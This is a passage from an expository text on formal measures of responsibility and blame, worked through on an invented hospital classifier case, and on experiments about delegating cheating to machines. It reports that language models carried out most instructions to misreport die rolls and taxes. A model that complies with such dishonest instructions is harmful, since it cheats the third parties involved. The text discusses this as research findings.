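If accuracy on a label is the wrong aim, a developer could try to train for people's well-being directly. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, propose this for any system that affects people. They borrow the social welfare function from economics, which scores a policy by its effects on everyone:

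$$W(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,w(x)\,u(x,y;\pi)\,\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the rule for allocating something scarce, such as places in a care programme. Each person has known features $x$ and a true outcome $y$. The person's gain under the rule is $u$, the weight given to that gain is $w$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the population.

Accuracy is a special case of this formula in which everyone gains 1 from a correct prediction and 0 from an incorrect one, and all the weights are equal. A developer who maximises accuracy is therefore using a welfare function. It is an odd one for a care programme, because it counts a correct prediction for a healthy patient as much as one for a patient about to have a crisis.

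Coots and colleagues also want to judge health algorithms by their consequences, and they warn that simple fairness rules can harm the people they are meant to protect. Their main example is a lung cancer risk score, with screening recommended above a risk of 2 per cent. In data from a large trial, 62 per cent of White participants, 74 per cent of Black participants and about 35 per cent of Asian and Hispanic participants were above this threshold. To screen 62 per cent of every group, doctors would have to lower the threshold to 1.2 per cent for Asian and Hispanic people and raise it to about 2.6 per cent for Black people. Many Black people who could expect to benefit from screening would then miss it, while many low-risk Asian and Hispanic people would face scans and possibly biopsies that were likely to do them more harm than good.

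This argument works best when screening one person doesn't prevent another from being screened. A care programme has limited places, so somebody has to compare one patient's gain with another's, and welfare functions disagree about how to do this. Suppose a health system can choose between three plans, which give two patients different numbers of extra healthy years:

| Plan | First patient | Second patient | Average | Geometric mean | Worst-off patient |
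|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | **6.0** | 4.5 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 5.5 | **5.3** | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | **5** |

Plan A is best under the utilitarian function, which uses the average. Plan B is best under the Nash function, which uses the geometric mean. Plan C is best under a function based on the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice, which counts only the worst-off person. Rosenfeld and Xu list all three functions, and data about the patients cannot settle which one is right.

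They accept that someone has to choose the weights, and they give this role to a "social planner", who may be a government, a company's management or an imaginary representative of society. They think designers should build tools that let policymakers apply their own values instead of the designers'. This is a reasonable division of labour, but it doesn't settle who has the authority to be the planner when the hospital, the insurer and the patients disagree.

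The formula also requires a measure of $u$, the patient's gain from extra care, which nobody observes directly. A developer who measured it by the reduction in spending would repeat the original mistake of substituting spending for need. A manufacturer that sells one score to many health systems would also have to choose one welfare function for all of them or let each one adjust it. A hospital that never adjusted it would be in much the same position as a clinic that never changed its threshold from 0.5.

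## A doctor and a classifier miss the same illness: formal measures of responsibility

A hospital's blame for a harmful decision rule depends partly on what the hospital should have known and what a better rule would have cost. Computer scientists have proposed several formulas for measuring blame, but they disagree even about simple cases, such as the following invented one.

At a hospital, a classifier and a doctor separately read every scan for signs of a treatable illness, and each either flags the patient or doesn't. The hospital can set the classifier's threshold at 0.5, where it misses 40 per cent of ill patients, or at 0.1, where it misses only 5 per cent but raises many more false alarms. It chooses 0.5. The doctor misses 10 per cent of ill patients, and we can assume the two readers' misses are independent. An ill patient's scan gets a score of 0.3, so the classifier doesn't flag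 her. The doctor doesn't flag her either, and she goes untreated.

A lot depends on how the hospital combines the two readings. Under a both-flag rule, it treats only patients whom both readers flag, while under an either-flag rule, one flag is enough. Neither reader flagged this patient, so the patient goes untreated under both rules.

### Degree of responsibility

A structural causal model represents such a case with variables and equations. Some variables describe the background, such as what the scan looks like and how tired the doctor is, and the model takes their values as given. An equation determines each of the others. Let $T$ be the threshold, and let $C$ and $D$ be 1 if the classifier and the doctor flag the patient and 0 if they don't. $C$ is 1 if the score of 0.3 is at least $T$. Finally, let $U$ be 1 if the patient goes untreated:

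$$U = 1 - C\,D \;\;\text{(both-flag rule)}, \qquad U = (1-C)(1-D) \;\;\text{(either-flag rule)}.$$

To work out what would have happened if the doctor had flagged the patient, we replace the doctor's equation with $D = 1$, keep the others and recalculate. Under the either-flag rule, $U$ changes to 0, so the doctor's failure to flag her made the difference. Under the both-flag rule, $U$ is still 1 because the classifier didn't flag her. We get the same results if we suppose that the classifier had flagged her instead of the doctor. On this simple test, neither failure caused anything under the both-flag rule, although an ill patient went untreated.

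Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid this result by using a definition of causation from Halpern and Judea Pearl that lets us change other variables first. If the doctor had flagged the patient, everything would have depended on the classifier, so the classifier's failure to flag her counts as a cause. The more changes we have to make first, the lower the degree of responsibility:

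$$\text{degree of responsibility} = \frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before this one matters. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote could decide the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the six has a degree of 1. Anything that isn't a cause has a degree of 0.

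Under the both-flag rule, one other change is needed, so each reader has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Under the either-flag rule, no other change is needed, so each has a degree of 1. The hospital's choice of threshold has the same degree as the classifier's reading, because the classifier would have flagged her at a threshold of 0.1.

The two readers' degrees add up to 1 under one rule and 2 under the other, so they are not shares of a fixed total. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, propose assigning shares with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing up a joint result. They start from the lowest chance of harm the agents could have achieved together. Then they replace each agent's best choice with its actual choice, one agent at a time, and average each agent's effect on the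 chance of harm over every possible order.

In their example, two cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes. Braking would have given the first car an 80 per cent chance of stopping and the second a 40 per cent chance. The first car's degree of responsibility for the crash is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24. These add up to 0.88 rather than 1 because there would have been a 12 per cent chance of a crash even if both had braked. The method gives each of the hospital's two readers a degree of responsibility of 1/2 under both rules.

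Chockler and Halpern's measure is also a poor guide to how much influence someone had. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) discusses an election in which one voter controls 1,000 votes and another controls one, and both support the winner. If the first voter could have split the 1,000 votes between the candidates, the second has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because an even split would have made the single vote decisive. If the 1,000 votes must go to one candidate as a block, the single vote could never be decisive. The degree therefore depends on which changes the modeller allows.

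### What the doctor knew

The degree of responsibility takes the facts as known. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility an agent could have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

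Suppose that a competent reader would have seen a 60 per cent chance of illness in our patient's scan, but the doctor was in a hurry and saw only 2 per cent. The doctor knows that the classifier flags 60 per cent of ill patients. Under the both-flag rule, failing to flag an ill patient has a degree of responsibility of 1 if the classifier flags her and 1/2 if it doesn't, which averages 0.8. Under the either-flag rule, the doctor's failure matters only if the classifier misses her too, so the average is 0.4. Multiplying by the chance of illness gives the degree of blame:

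| Measure for the doctor | Both-flag rule | Either-flag rule |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 0.5 | 1 |
| Degree of blame, using a competent reader's estimate | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Degree of blame, using the doctor's own estimate | 0.016 | 0.008 |

The two measures rank the rules in opposite orders. Under the either-flag rule, the doctor could reasonably have hoped that the classifier would catch an illness the doctor missed. That lowers the doctor's blame as judged beforehand, even though treatment turned out to depend entirely on the doctor's reading.

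The choice between the last two rows matters much more than the choice of rule. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and whose patient dies. Given what the doctor actually believed, the degree of blame is 0. A lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known about this well-documented danger and measured the patient's blood pressure. Given what the doctor would then have believed, the degree is high. The formula doesn't specify which beliefs to use, and Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories use what the agent believed, what the agent should have believed, or what the agent believed after the event.

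### The hospital's blameworthiness

The measures so far ignore what it would have cost to act differently. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, include this cost. They compare an action $a$ with an alternative $a'$. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which $a$ raises the probability of the bad outcome compared with $a'$, or 0 if it doesn't raise it. If $c$ is the expected cost of each action, then

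$$\text{blameworthiness} = \delta \times \frac{N - \max(c(a') - c(a),\,0)}{N}.$$

The number $N$ must be larger than the cost of any available action. The larger it is, the less the cost counts as an excuse. If there are several alternatives, the agent's blameworthiness is the highest value calculated for any of them.

The bad outcome for the hospital is that the classifier misses an ill patient. The probability of this is 0.40 at the threshold the hospital chose and 0.05 at the lower one, so $\delta$ is 0.35. Suppose that the extra false alarms at the lower threshold would have taken 20 units of staff time per ill patient, and that $N$ is 100. The hospital's blameworthiness is then 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28. If it could also have reduced misses to 1 per cent by using 90 extra units, that comparison would give 0.39 × 0.1 = 0.039, so the larger figure of 0.28 would still apply.

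Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that how much the cost should count is somewhat subjective. The hospital's blameworthiness would be 0.07 with $N$ at 25 and 0.34 with $N$ at 1,000. The cost comes from the agent's own utility function, so if the hospital disliked the extra work three times as much, the cost would be 60 and its blameworthiness would fall to 0.14, unless whoever chose $N$ raised it to compensate. A critic would therefore want to use the costs that a reasonable hospital would recognise.

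The hospital's blameworthiness also depends on which outcome we blame it for. The classifier's miss harms the patient only if it leaves her untreated. Under the both-flag rule, an ill patient goes untreated 46 per cent of the time at the higher threshold and 14.5 per cent at the lower one, which gives a blameworthiness of 0.25. Under the either-flag rule, she goes untreated only if both readers miss her, so the probabilities are 4 and 0.5 per cent and the blameworthiness is 0.028. Having the doctor as a second reader therefore reduces the hospital's blame for its threshold by about nine-tenths, but only if the doctor's flag alone is enough for treatment.

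As with the doctor, we may not want to use the probabilities that the hospital believed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a drunk driver who sincerely thinks an accident is unlikely, and let us use whichever probabilities seem most appropriate. Suppose the vendor claimed in its brochure that the classifier misses 10 per cent of ill patients at a threshold of 0.5, but the rate in the hospital's own records was 40 per cent. The hospital's blameworthiness would be 0.04 if we use the brochure and 0.28 if we use the records. Most people would probably use the records if they were easy to check, as they may have been for the hospital whose records exposed the bias in the spending score.

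### What the hospital intended

A hospital that accepts more missed illnesses to save work seems different from one that wants patients to go untreated. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner test whether an agent intended to affect an outcome by asking, roughly, whether it would still have chosen the action if the action had no effect on that outcome. More exactly, they look for the smallest set of outcomes such that, if the agent would get those outcomes whatever it did, some other action would be at least as good. The agent intended to affect the outcomes in that set.

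Suppose a missed illness is a loss of 40 units in the hospital's utility function, and the extra work is still a loss of 20 units per ill patient.

| Option | Loss from misses | Loss from extra work | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.5 | 16 | 0 | −16 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 2 | 20 | −22 |
| Threshold 0.1, if the workload stayed light anyway | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Threshold 0.1, if 40% of illnesses were missed anyway | 16 | 20 | −36 |

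The hospital prefers the threshold of 0.5. If the workload would stay light at either threshold, the hospital would switch to 0.1, so it intended the lighter workload. If the number of misses would be the same at either threshold, it would have even less reason to switch, so the misses were an unintended side effect. The hospital is still blameworthy for them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat blameworthiness and intention as separate parts of moral responsibility and leave open how to combine them.

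An insurer might choose the same threshold because untreated patients cost it less. If it would save that money whatever threshold it chose, it would have no reason to prefer 0.5, so it did intend the missed treatments. The classifier and its labels would be the same in both cases.

The test's result also depends on how we describe the case. The hospital intended the classifier to flag fewer patients because that saved work. If the causal model used a single variable for "not flagged" and "missed", the hospital would also count as intending the misses. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same dependence in a version of the trolley problem where a man's body stops a runaway trolley before it reaches five others. Whoever diverted the trolley intended to hit him, but counts as intending his death only if the model uses one variable for both the hit and the death.

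In this framework, choosing an action intentionally requires that no alternative had a higher expected utility. If a missed illness lowered the hospital's utility by more than about 57 units (20 divided by 0.35), the lower threshold would have had a higher expected utility, and the hospital's choice of 0.5 would count as unintended. That seems right if someone installed the software and never looked at the setting, but wrong if a committee discussed the threshold for an hour and made an arithmetic mistake.

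Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define both blameworthiness and intention in terms of an agent's epistemic state, which consists of the causal models the agent considers possible, a probability for each, and a utility function. They concede that agents don't really have complete probabilities and utilities. But a hospital has meeting minutes, budgets and staff who can explain their reasons, so we can reconstruct some of its beliefs and preferences.

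The classifier has much less to reconstruct. Its score of 0.3 may count as a probability that the patient is ill, but the classifier needn't represent treatment or what happens to people who don't get it. As-if utilities wouldn't help, because many utility functions fit the same labels and the intention test can give a different result for each. We could instead calculate the classifier's blameworthiness from the probabilities and costs we think it should have had. But the result would measure how far a product falls short of our standard, which seems closer to a quality test than to blame.

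### Responsibility without a utility function

*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) proposes a definition of responsibility that needs no utility function. An agent is responsible for an outcome if it had control over its action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed that it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. Beckers assumes that an AI system has control whenever its program runs correctly, a much weaker condition than philosophers usually require.

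The third condition sounds circular, so Beckers replaces it with two alternatives. An agent meets the condition if some other action would have made the outcome less likely, or if some other action would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it.

The second alternative matters when an agent is sure that the harm will happen anyway. Suppose each reader under the both-flag rule is certain that the other won't flag the patient. Neither can then change the patient's chance of treatment, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives both a blameworthiness of 0. Beckers discusses two assassins who shoot the same victim, each certain that the other will shoot. He rejects any definition that finds neither responsible, because each could have refrained from causing the death at no risk to the victim. By the same reasoning, a doctor who thinks the patient may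 be ill is responsible for not flagging her, even if the classifier's reading has already ruled out treatment.

Beckers puts the probability of the harm first and uses the probability of causing it only to break ties. The philosophers Braham and van Hees hold roughly that only the probability of causing the harm matters, and Beckers objects with the example of a bomb that explodes if either of two assassins turns on a switch. The second assassin thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the first will do so, and turns on his own switch to make sure. Because of the wiring, this gives him a 40 per cent chance of causing the explosion, whereas leaving his switch off would have given him a 60 per cent chance. On Braham and van Hees's condition he is therefore not responsible, although he made the explosion certain.

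Beckers also objects to the definition of causation that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest. It is a later version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, in which we may hold other variables at their actual values but not change them. Suppose our doctor copies the classifier's reading without looking at the scan. Under the both-flag rule, this version counts the classifier's reading as a cause but not the doctor's. If the classifier had flagged the patient, the doctor would have too, and the hospital would have treated her, but a flag from the doctor alone would not have led to treatment.

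This has the same structure as a case that Beckers takes from Rosenberg and Glymour. A gang leader orders his men to join him in a shooting in which any one shot would kill, and only the leader counts as a cause of the death. (The older version, which Chockler and Halpern used, gives the classifier a degree of 1 and the copying doctor 1/2.)

Under the test from the first section, a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. Beckers's own definition also requires that some alternative action would not have caused the outcome by the same route. The both-flag rule guarantees that the patient goes untreated without the doctor's flag, so the copying doctor is a cause. That seems right, since otherwise doctors could escape responsibility by paying less attention.

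The definition also allows for degrees of responsibility, which depend mainly on how much the agent's action raised the probability of the harm. For an ill patient under the both-flag rule, the doctor's failure to flag her raises the chance that she goes untreated from 40 to 100 per cent, and the classifier's failure raises it from 10 to 100 per cent. Under the either-flag rule, the doctor's failure raises it from 0 to 40 per cent and the classifier's from 0 to 10. So the reader that misses more illnesses is more responsible under the both-flag rule and less responsible under the either-flag rule. Beckers cites experiments by Kirfel and Lagnado in which people's judgements followed this pattern.

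Beckers adds to this a second term for how much the agent raised its own chance of causing the harm, multiplied by a weight that the definition leaves open. Under the both-flag rule, if a doctor already knows that the classifier didn't flag the patient, the doctor's degree of responsibility comes entirely from this term. Setting the weight involves a value judgement, as setting $N$ does.

Dropping the utility function only partly solves the problem of applying these definitions to a classifier. Beckers still requires the agent to have beliefs about what would follow from each action, and a classifier that only estimates the chance of illness has no beliefs about what treatment would do. Beckers also regards responsibility as a weaker notion that comes before blame, and says that a theory of blame would have to bring in harm and cost.

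### When the classifier decides whether to ask the doctor

In many hospitals, the doctor wouldn't read every scan. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, study an arrangement in which the classifier decides when it is confident and refers uncertain cases to a human. They compare each error with what the human would have decided alone.

| Would the human have made the same error? | Did the classifier refer the case? | Who is responsible |
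|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The human |
| Yes | No | The classifier and whoever designed the referral mechanism |
| No | No | The classifier and whoever designed the referral mechanism |

Qi and colleagues tested the framework on a collection of 5,863 chest X-rays, using a weak network as the classifier and a stronger one in place of the doctor. The F1-score, which reflects both misses and false alarms, fell from 0.896 when the stronger network read everything to 0.831 when the classifier referred only some cases to it. They treat this drop as the overall blameworthiness of introducing the classifier. Of the 158 errors, the stronger network would have avoided 73 and made the other 85, of which the classifier referred only 2. The classifier and the designer were therefore responsible for 156 errors and the "doctor" for 2.

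In 83 of those 156 cases, a referral would have changed nothing. Qi and colleagues hold the classifier responsible anyway, because their standard is that an AI system should always consider whether asking a human might help. This is a reasonable rule for designers, who can't know in advance which errors a doctor would catch, but it makes the count a poor measure of who caused the harm. Our patient's doctor missed her illness too, so under this framework the doctor would be responsible if the classifier had referred her, and otherwise the classifier and its designer would be.

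### Who could have guaranteed treatment

Another group of researchers defines responsibility without probabilities. An agent is responsible for a harm if it had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever anyone else did. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) adds that having such a strategy at some point in the decision process is enough. The usual name is counterfactual responsibility, but most of the measures above are also counterfactual, so "strategic responsibility" is clearer.

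Under the either-flag rule, each reader could have guaranteed treatment by flagging the patient, so both are responsible. Neither is responsible under the both-flag rule, because neither could have guaranteed treatment alone. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) calls the first result diffusion of responsibility, which can lead each party to blame the other, and the second a responsibility gap. In its example of a gap, a death-row prisoner can receive clemency only if both a board and the state governor support it. If both refuse and a DNA test later shows that the prisoner was innocent, neither is strategically responsible for the execution.

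This definition is one interpretation of the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued against that principle in 1969. In a version of his counterexample that Beckers discusses, Jones poisons Smith, unaware that Black would otherwise have manipulated Jones into shooting Smith. Jones seems responsible for the death, although he couldn't have prevented it. A doctor who carelessly clears an ill patient seems responsible in the same way, even if the patient would have gone untreated anyway because of the classifier's reading.

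Requiring a guarantee is also very strict. A flag can't guarantee treatment if the pharmacy might run out of the drug, so the requirement, taken literally, would excuse both readers even under the either-flag rule. Some researchers therefore ask only whether the agent failed to take the most effective action available.

### Responsibility for the gap

Making people decide in order can reduce the gap, because those who decide later know what the others did. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) give an example with three factories whose pollutants can kill the fish in three lakes. They consider simultaneous decisions probably the worst way to enforce individual responsibility there. Suppose our hospital still treats a patient only if both the doctor and the classifier flag her, but the classifier now reads each scan first and the doctor sees the result.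 If the classifier flags an ill patient and the doctor doesn't, the doctor is responsible, because the doctor could have guaranteed treatment. But if the classifier doesn't flag her, the doctor can't get her treated and the gap remains.

In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) propose a fix for such cases. An agent has second-order responsibility for a harm if nobody is strategically responsible for it and the agent could have guaranteed that the harm wouldn't occur without someone being responsible. For example, if a conference never assigns a submitted paper to a reviewer, no reviewer is responsible for the missing review, but the chair is responsible for the fact that nobody is.

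By flagging the patient, the classifier would have guaranteed that she either got treatment or had a doctor who was responsible for withholding it. So if we count the classifier as an agent, it has second-order responsibility:

| Classifier (reads first) | Doctor | Patient | Strategically responsible | Second-order responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flags | flags | treated | – | – |
| flags | doesn't flag | untreated | doctor | – |
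| doesn't flag | flags | untreated | nobody | classifier |
| doesn't flag | doesn't flag | untreated | nobody | classifier |

If the doctor read the scans first, the doctor would have the second-order responsibility. If the doctor and the classifier decided simultaneously, neither would have it, because neither could have guaranteed anything.

With more agents, there may be nobody with second-order responsibility either, and we then have to look for someone responsible for that. Jiang and Naumov prove that if $n$ agents each act once in a fixed order, and some combination of actions would have avoided the harm, the search always ends with somebody responsible at order $n$ or lower. In general, checking whether a given order is enough to find somebody responsible quickly becomes intractable as the number of agents grows. An alternative is to blame the smallest group that could have prevented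 the harm by acting together, which here means both readers. Jiang and Naumov prefer higher-order responsibility because a group's members can still blame each other.

*Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023), which introduced the hierarchy of gaps, also offers a way to assign responsibility without going to the second order. An agent is responsible for "seeing to" an outcome if it could guarantee that outcome from the start, kept that ability throughout, and removed the last chance of any other outcome. When the classifier reads first under the both-flag rule, its failure to flag the patient guarantees that she will go untreated, so the classifier sees to that outcome and the doctor doesn't. Under the either-flag rule, neither reader sees to it, although both are strategically responsible.

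These answers assign responsibility to a program, which can't be held accountable. In a footnote, Jiang and Naumov say that responsibility for the actions of artificial agents should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers for now. We can reach a similar result by not counting the classifier as an agent and treating its reading as a consequence of the threshold. The hospital then acts first and the doctor second. The hospital has second-order responsibility because a threshold of 0.1 would have guaranteed that either the patient got treatment or the doctor was responsible for withholding it. Even if we counted the classifier as an agent, the hospital would have second-order responsibility if it also chose the both-flag rule, because the either-flag rule would have left no responsibility gap.

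Neither of these results depends on what the hospital knew or why it chose as it did. If the treatment were dangerous for healthy people, the hospital would have a good reason to require two flags, but it would still have second-order responsibility for every ill patient the classifier missed. To take that reason into account, we would have to go back to how bad each kind of error is.

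## A die-roll game: people who let a machine cheat for them

Most of the formal measures depend on what the hospital knew and wanted when it chose its threshold. But people can often get what they want from a machine without having to state it, which may make them more willing to do wrong. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a die-roll game in which people could earn more by lying.

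Each participant watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one US cent per point they reported, whatever the die had shown. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

### Three ways to instruct the machine

In the first study, Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned 597 Americans to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three had to leave the reporting to a simple program, and each group instructed it in a different way.

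The first of these groups wrote explicit rules by entering, for each face of the die, the number the program should report. To cheat, they had to write down, for example, that a 1 should become a 6. The second group chose one of three sets of examples for the program to learn from. In one set the reports matched the rolls, in another every report was a 6, and in the third some reports were higher than the rolls. The third group set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The program then changed randomly chosen rolls until they added up to a target that depended on the dial and was between 35 and 60.

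The second study, with 801 people, was the same except that the last three groups could choose to report the rolls themselves. The table includes only those who used the program.

| Method of reporting | Participants (study 1, study 2) | Honest, approximately | 95% interval, study 1 | 95% interval, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a machine | 152, 205 | 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| Explicit rules | 142, 104 | 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
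| Choice of training data | 150, 103 | 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Goal on a dial | 153, 99 | 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

Someone who writes "always report 6" and someone who picks the training examples with only sixes seem to want the same thing, but the second person conveys it through the training labels instead of stating it, much as a developer does when choosing what a classifier should predict. The dial is close to a utility function, since it sets the weight of money relative to accuracy, but the person who turns it never has to mention a false report.

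The manufacturer of the health-care score also passed on a preference by choosing a label, though it probably didn't foresee whom the score would leave out. The people in the die game had a better idea of what they were choosing. Köbis and colleagues showed the three sets of examples to a separate group and asked what the program would do with each. For every set, the most common prediction was correct.

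In a further study, participants saw agents' past reports before choosing an agent to report for them, much as a buyer might choose a classifier by its track record. They preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

### What the game shows about motive

The first study assigned people to methods at random, so the method itself must have caused most of the difference in honesty. Köbis and colleagues think that lying damages people's self-image, and that a vague instruction reduces the damage. *Tempted to cheat?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, compares using the dial to asking someone to "minimize my tax burden" and looking away, instead of telling them how to lie on the form. The economist Agne Kajackaite, who was not involved in the research, gave Scientific American a similar explanation.

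The explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate this motive. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been honest 14 per cent of the time, about the rate observed. The results also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported, but random settings would have raised those too. Most people probably didn't set the dial at random, since its ends had clear labels. But some may have chosen a middle position as a compromise without thinking much about what it meant, and others may have taken the word "profit" on the dial as a sign that the researchers considered profit a legitimate aim.

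In the second study, about half of the participants delegated, whichever method they had. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more would delegate when the method offered a better excuse, so this result is another reason to doubt that people delegate to get an excuse. People may take advantage of a vague instruction when they have to give one, but there is little sign that they sought the opportunity.

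Vagueness also doesn't explain why a quarter of the people who wrote explicit rules cheated, compared with a twentieth of those who reported for themselves. The researchers hadn't expected this difference. Perhaps it is easier to write one dishonest rule than to lie repeatedly. The researchers also asked participants about guilt and other moral emotions, but found no clear pattern in the answers.

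Whether people were instructing a machine may have mattered less than how they gave the instructions. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human assistant and a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, with no significant difference between those for the human and those for the model (p = 0.12). A fourth study used a tax game, with the tax going to the Red Cross. Participants wanted human assistants to declare 85.0 per cent of their income and machines to declare 82.9 per cent, a significant but small difference. No participant used a dial to instruct a human assistant, so we don't know whether people would have been just as dishonest as when they used one to instruct a machine.

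Human assistants carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although they earned more by complying. Four language models from 2023 and 2024 carried out about 95 per cent of them in the die game and 60 per cent in the tax game. A classifier can't refuse at all, so one that learned from past rejections to turn down qualified applicants would do so even where an employee doing it by hand might object.

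Participants in the die game could gain at most 25 cents by cheating, and only the researchers lost money. Earlier studies found that behaviour in such games predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices, so the game probably measures a real tendency to cheat. But a bank manager who sets a goal for a lending model has far more to gain, and also more to lose if someone discovers the instructions. We can't infer much about how often such managers would cheat from the percentages in an online sample of Americans.

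### Blame for a vague instruction

A vague instruction might also protect the person who gives it from other people's blame. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in Britain and the United States to judge a fictional bank robbery. In one version, a man tells an AI system to make money quickly by hacking into bank accounts, and it does. In another, he only tells it to make money quickly, and it decides to hack the accounts. Other participants read versions with the roles reversed, in which the AI gives the instruction and the man does the hacking. They rated each party's blame from 0 to 100:

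| Who instructed whom | Instruction | Blame for the instructor | Blame for the hacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human instructed AI | hack the accounts | 87 | 47 |
| Human instructed AI | make money | 50 | 74 |
| AI instructed human | hack the accounts | 57 | 87 |
| AI instructed human | make money | 25 | 94 |

The differences between instructor and hacker were moderate to very large. From the top row to the bottom, they were 0.96, 0.48, 0.73 and 1.80 standard deviations of the difference between each participant's two ratings. Ratings of how far each party caused the theft followed the same pattern. For example, when the human ordered the hacking, he was rated 82 and the AI 62.

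Participants blamed a human more than an AI for giving the same instruction or doing the same hacking. But the groups being compared were recruited separately and had average ages of about 38 and 45, so some of the difference may be due to who took part.

The man who asked only for money received much less blame than the man who ordered the hacking. If people judged real deployers this way, a deployer could use a vague goal to escape blame for what the machine does, a practice philosophers call agency laundering. But the man in the story made an innocent request and had no reason to expect a crime. In the die game, the program could increase a participant's profit only by misreporting the rolls. Observers who knew this might be less forgiving, but neither study tested that.

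### Where observers and formulas disagree

Carro and Lagnado also asked how likely the theft would have been without each party's contribution. In the version where the man orders the hacking, the average answers were 24 out of 100 without him and 22 without the AI. Each therefore seems to have raised the chance of the theft by about the same amount, and a formula based only on that increase would give them about equal blame. The participants gave the man nearly twice as much blame as the AI, perhaps partly because they thought he could foresee the theft better than the AI could (81 against 52). That would also raise his degree of blame in Chockler and Halpern's sense.

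When the man asks only for money, the formula matches the participants' judgments more closely. The theft would have been less likely without the AI (19) than without the man (41), and participants gave the AI more of the blame.

They disagree again when the story has more parties. In one experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The man's blame for asking for money fell from 50 to 28, although he had given the same instruction with the same result. Describing the AI this way would not change the result of any formula based on how much he raised the chance of the theft. In another experiment, they added a developer who had skipped the security tests. Ratings of the man fell, even though he now also left the AI unsupervised, while ratings of the AI hardly changed. People might therefore blame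 a deployer less just because a classifier has many parts and suppliers.

### Punishing people who followed advice

Ratings of blame cost nothing, so people may give them without much thought. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) made punishment costly. Decision-makers could keep 100 points, worth 4 pounds, or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Some had first read advice from another person or from GPT-4, which recommended either the selfish or the generous option. Then 633 Americans judged every combination of advice and choice. For each, they could spend up to 20 of their own 70 points to punish the decision-maker, who lost 3 points for every point spent.

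On average, they spent 5.3 points punishing selfish choices and 2.0 punishing generous ones. This difference accounted for about 20 per cent of the relevant variation in punishment (partial eta squared). For a selfish choice made without advice, they spent 5.4 points. The table shows the results for choices made with advice. Responsibility is on a scale from 0 (all with the decision-maker) to 100 (all with the adviser).

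| Selfish choice after | Points spent, human adviser | Points spent, AI adviser | Responsibility, human adviser | Responsibility, AI adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| following selfish advice | 4.4 | 4.3 | 38 | 36 |
| defying generous advice | 6.2 | 6.0 | 16 | 17 |

Selfish advice reduced the punishment and generous advice increased it, but these effects were small, accounting for about 2 and 1 per cent of the variation. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made no detectable difference to the punishment. People assigned slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI when the decision-maker followed selfish advice (p = 0.036), but this accounted for only 0.2 per cent of the variation.

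With or without advice, the selfish choice lost the charity 40 points and gained the decision-maker 40, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula assigns it the same blameworthiness. The participants' judgments matched the formula in not depending on who gave the advice, but they did depend on what the advice was. This seems reasonable if ignoring good advice reveals something about a person's character, which the formula isn't meant to measure.

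The stakes were again small. Punishing a selfish choice cost about 21 pence on average, and only one participant in ten had a choice carried out. Participants couldn't punish the advisers, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have paid to punish an AI. In *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm*, Dolan (2026) reports experiments with more than 6,000 people, in which participants gave up their own money to punish unfair machines as often as unfair humans.

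### Who gets the blame when the machine can't take it

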